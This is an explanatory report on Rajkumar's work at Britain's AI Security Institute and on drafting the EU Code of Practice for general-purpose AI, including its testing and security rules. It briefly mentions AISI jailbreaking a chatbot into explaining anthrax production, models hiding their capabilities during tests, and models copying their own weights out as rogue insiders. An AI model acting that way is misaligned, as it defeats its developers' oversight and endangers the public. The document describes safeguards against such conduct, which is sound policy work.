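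AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one exercise, an automated program sent a chatbot thousands of prompts, and AISI staff got it to explain how to make anthrax. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model.

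Critics mostly accept that the testing is good but worry that the institute has little power to require it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the institute because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request after 17 days, but the episode exposed a weakness that had been in the institute's design since 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access, for instance by helping British testing firms and by developing ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Rajkumar had co-written papers on identifying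 and tracing agents.

The New York Times reported further complaints that AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train the top models and that the institute keeps much of its own research private. AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both accounts may be partly true, since access depends on what each company agrees to. The institute's departing chief scientist gave the best reply on secrecy, writing in *Reflections on AISI* that its technical work often shapes government decisions behind the scenes. The essay gives one concrete case from 2024, when officials asked for help with the technical wording of the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. This account is weak evidence, because it comes from an insider and outsiders can't see the work.

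On 30 November 2026 Burnham had AISI publish a letter warning him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute called this judgment highly uncertain, but saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to draft international standards for the G20 to discuss. The government's Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent tests by the institute, but his announcement did not legally require them to accept.

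## What was his part in the EU Code of Practice, and what has he done since?

In September 2024, the month after Rajkumar announced that he had left the British civil service, the European Commission's AI Office appointed him one of 13 experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. He and Daniel Privitera were vice-chairs of the working group on technical risk mitigation, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

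### Why the AI Act needed a Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that it is a type of product safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, the detailed technical rules that European standards bodies write. Those standards did not yet exist for general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act sets duties for all providers of these models, and Article 55 adds more for providers of models with systemic risk, those that could cause large-scale harm. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk and protect the models from theft, but the Act does not specify how much testing or protection is enough.

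The Code fills in the details until the standards are ready. A company can also show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from people who answered an open call. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, and wanted a mix of genders and countries. Independence included having no financial interests, presumably in the companies the Code would cover.

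The experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and governance. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission described the chairs' job as "synthesising submissions". An initial consultation brought in 427 submissions, the first draft (14 November 2024) another 354, and the second (19 December) another 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Chairs and vice-chairs also met AI companies in separate workshops and presented their work to national governments and the European Parliament. Rajkumar's group discussed the second draft on 13 January 2025. The third draft followed on 11 March, about three weeks later than planned,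 and the final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

Rajkumar was one of three people in charge of one of the Code's four working groups. His Oxford profile describes him as "leading the drafting" of the Code, which is fair only as a description of the 13 together. His group covered the safeguards that a company puts in place once it knows what could go wrong, and these became two of the ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups signed that chapter jointly without marking who wrote which clause, so none of it can safely be credited to Rajkumar alone.

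### What the chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. When it was published, the drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, no earlier document had set out so clearly what testing and security the EU wants from frontier AI companies.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, named four risks that every signatory must examine:

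- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Before releasing a model that is good at finding security flaws, for example, a company has to define measurable levels of capability, at least one of them higher than the model has reached, and explain which levels it considers acceptable and why. Then it tests the model. The testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a real attacker would, and allow for the possibility that it hides what it can do. The company compares the results with its levels, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before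 it can go ahead. Before the model goes on the market, the company has to send the AI Office a report with its reasoning, its test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

The company must normally have independent evaluators test the model too. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as a further source of uncertainty.

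Companies set their own levels, which is the chapter's weak point. They have to justify those levels to the AI Office, but the chapter has no common threshold for when a model's hacking skills, for example, become unacceptable. Two companies with equally capable models could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed the Code.

### Safety mitigations

The commitment on safety mitigations contains a single measure, which requires a company's safeguards to be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attack, for example by users who use prompts to get around the model's restrictions or who retrain it. The company must also consider how it releases the model, because a filter on its own servers is of little use once anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

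Eight examples of safeguards follow, none of them compulsory. They include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access first to vetted users. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters explained that they had not prescribed a fixed set because few safeguards were known to work, and a list could go out of date or even become "actively counterproductive". That is a reasonable argument in such a young field, but without a fixed set, the AI Office has to decide case by case what counts as appropriate. The company must still test whether its safeguards hold up under attack and report their limitations.

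One example is close to Rajkumar's own research. The second draft's list of safety mitigations had nothing on AI agents. The third draft added tools to "promote safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as reputation systems and ways to monitor incidents, and the final text also mentions "model identifications". Rajkumar had co-written papers on identifying and monitoring agents, but so had some of the researchers who might have commented on the drafts. Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, had also led a paper with him on technical AI governance. It is plausible that he supported the addition, but the resemblance to his research is not evidence that he wrote it.

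### How the security rules changed

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and nobody can take the copy back. The chapter therefore has a separate commitment on security. It exempts any model less capable than one already free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The first draft covered safety and security in one measure. Commenters wanted something more concrete, so the second draft named a standard, SL3, from the security scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at SL3 should be able to stop disloyal insiders and well-funded attackers who do not work for a state. SL4 is meant for attacks by states. The second draft also listed what companies had to do, including how strong the encryption on stored weights had to be.

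Companies then complained that the measures were too prescriptive. In the third draft the experts kept SL3 as the minimum but turned the list into examples of how to reach it. The final text has no fixed level.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | In line with SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | The company sets its own "Security Goal" |
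| Attackers to plan for | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | The same, with AI systems counted as possible insiders | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the company expects |
| Encrypting stored weights | Required, with at least 256-bit security | One example of how to reach SL3 | Required as appropriate, unless another method achieves the same objective |
| Attacks by states | More security encouraged if the company expects them | SL4 or equivalent if it foresees attackers that strong | No separate rule |

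The final version is looser than the March draft in that a company can aim lower than SL3, although it must still plan for outside attackers and insiders and take its model's abilities into account. It is tighter in that the listed measures are the default again, so a company that skips one must use an alternative and explain to the AI Office how it does the same job. The company must also report how far its security matches relevant standards or guidance. The text gives RAND's work as an example, so the AI Office can still compare the company's security with it.

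The Code still treats AI systems as possible insiders, as the March draft did. Companies must isolate their models, for instance in virtual machines, so that a model cannot copy its own weights to the outside. The drafters had added this in case a model went rogue inside the company that built it.

### Objections from both sides

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft went beyond the Act and called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". The experts accepted much of this. Besides loosening the security rules, they dropped the numerical targets they had tried in the second draft. One target had been for half of a company's licensees to report useful evidence about the gravest risks. They concluded that such numbers were inflexible and easy to game. They also cut the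 commitments on systemic risk from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, partly by merging them, and allowed smaller companies to write less detailed reports.

Their other answer to the complaint about burden was that very few companies would bear it. In a joint statement reproduced by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, the nine wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). But the Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that within a few years. If the Commission left the threshold alone, rules written for a handful of the largest developers could apply to many more. The nine urged the Commission to raise the threshold, take a model's abilities into account,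 or give companies a quick way to contest the systemic-risk label.

Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act had the opposite worry, objecting in March 2025 that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely optional. Under the final text, companies must consider such risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, when they draw up their initial list. But only the four named risks automatically go through the full process. Any other risk must first meet several criteria, one of which is being specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a bias that weaker models share would probably not qualify.

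In their joint statement, the drafters defended their approach by calling this link to the most advanced abilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition does contain the link, but it also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, so the legislators' objection had a basis in the Act too. The final text partly addressed that objection but did not give the legislators what they wanted.

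Civil society groups have also called the Code too industry-driven, according to BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*. Companies had their own workshops from the start. The Commission rightly described them as the Code's "main addressees", but it also gave them more direct access to the drafters than most participants had. In March 2025 the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

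### Who signed, and what happens now

BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the companies that committed to the Code. The list is unofficial and incomplete, and the same page misdates the second draft by five days. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and have them recalled. The Code remains voluntary, but not following it is now riskier, because a company outside it needs another way to convince the Commission that it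 complies.

In their joint statement, the drafters had warned that the AI Office would need many more people for this work. They wanted 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, plus a separate team to follow developments in frontier AI, which they said was nobody's job. Their model for recruitment was Britain's AI Security Institute, which Rajkumar had helped to set up. It had hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than government usually does, speeding up its procedures and sending recruiters to California. The nine also proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, with emergency updates in rare cases. They gave every two years as an example, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

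### Oxford, and his latest known position

During the drafting, Rajkumar became a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. His profile there listed the fellowship by April 2025. It did not describe any project at Oxford or give an end date.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared on the initiative's website on 11 July 2025, the day after the final text of the Code came out. It compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies were already doing voluntarily. Rajkumar is not one of its eight authors.

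The latest dated evidence of his position is a November 2025 copy of his Oxford profile, which lists him as a visiting fellow. Its wording had not changed since April and still described him as leading the drafting of the Code, which the Commission had published four months earlier. Because the profile was evidently out of date on that point, it does not firmly establish that he still held the fellowship in November. No later post is confirmed, and his work since then is undocumented.
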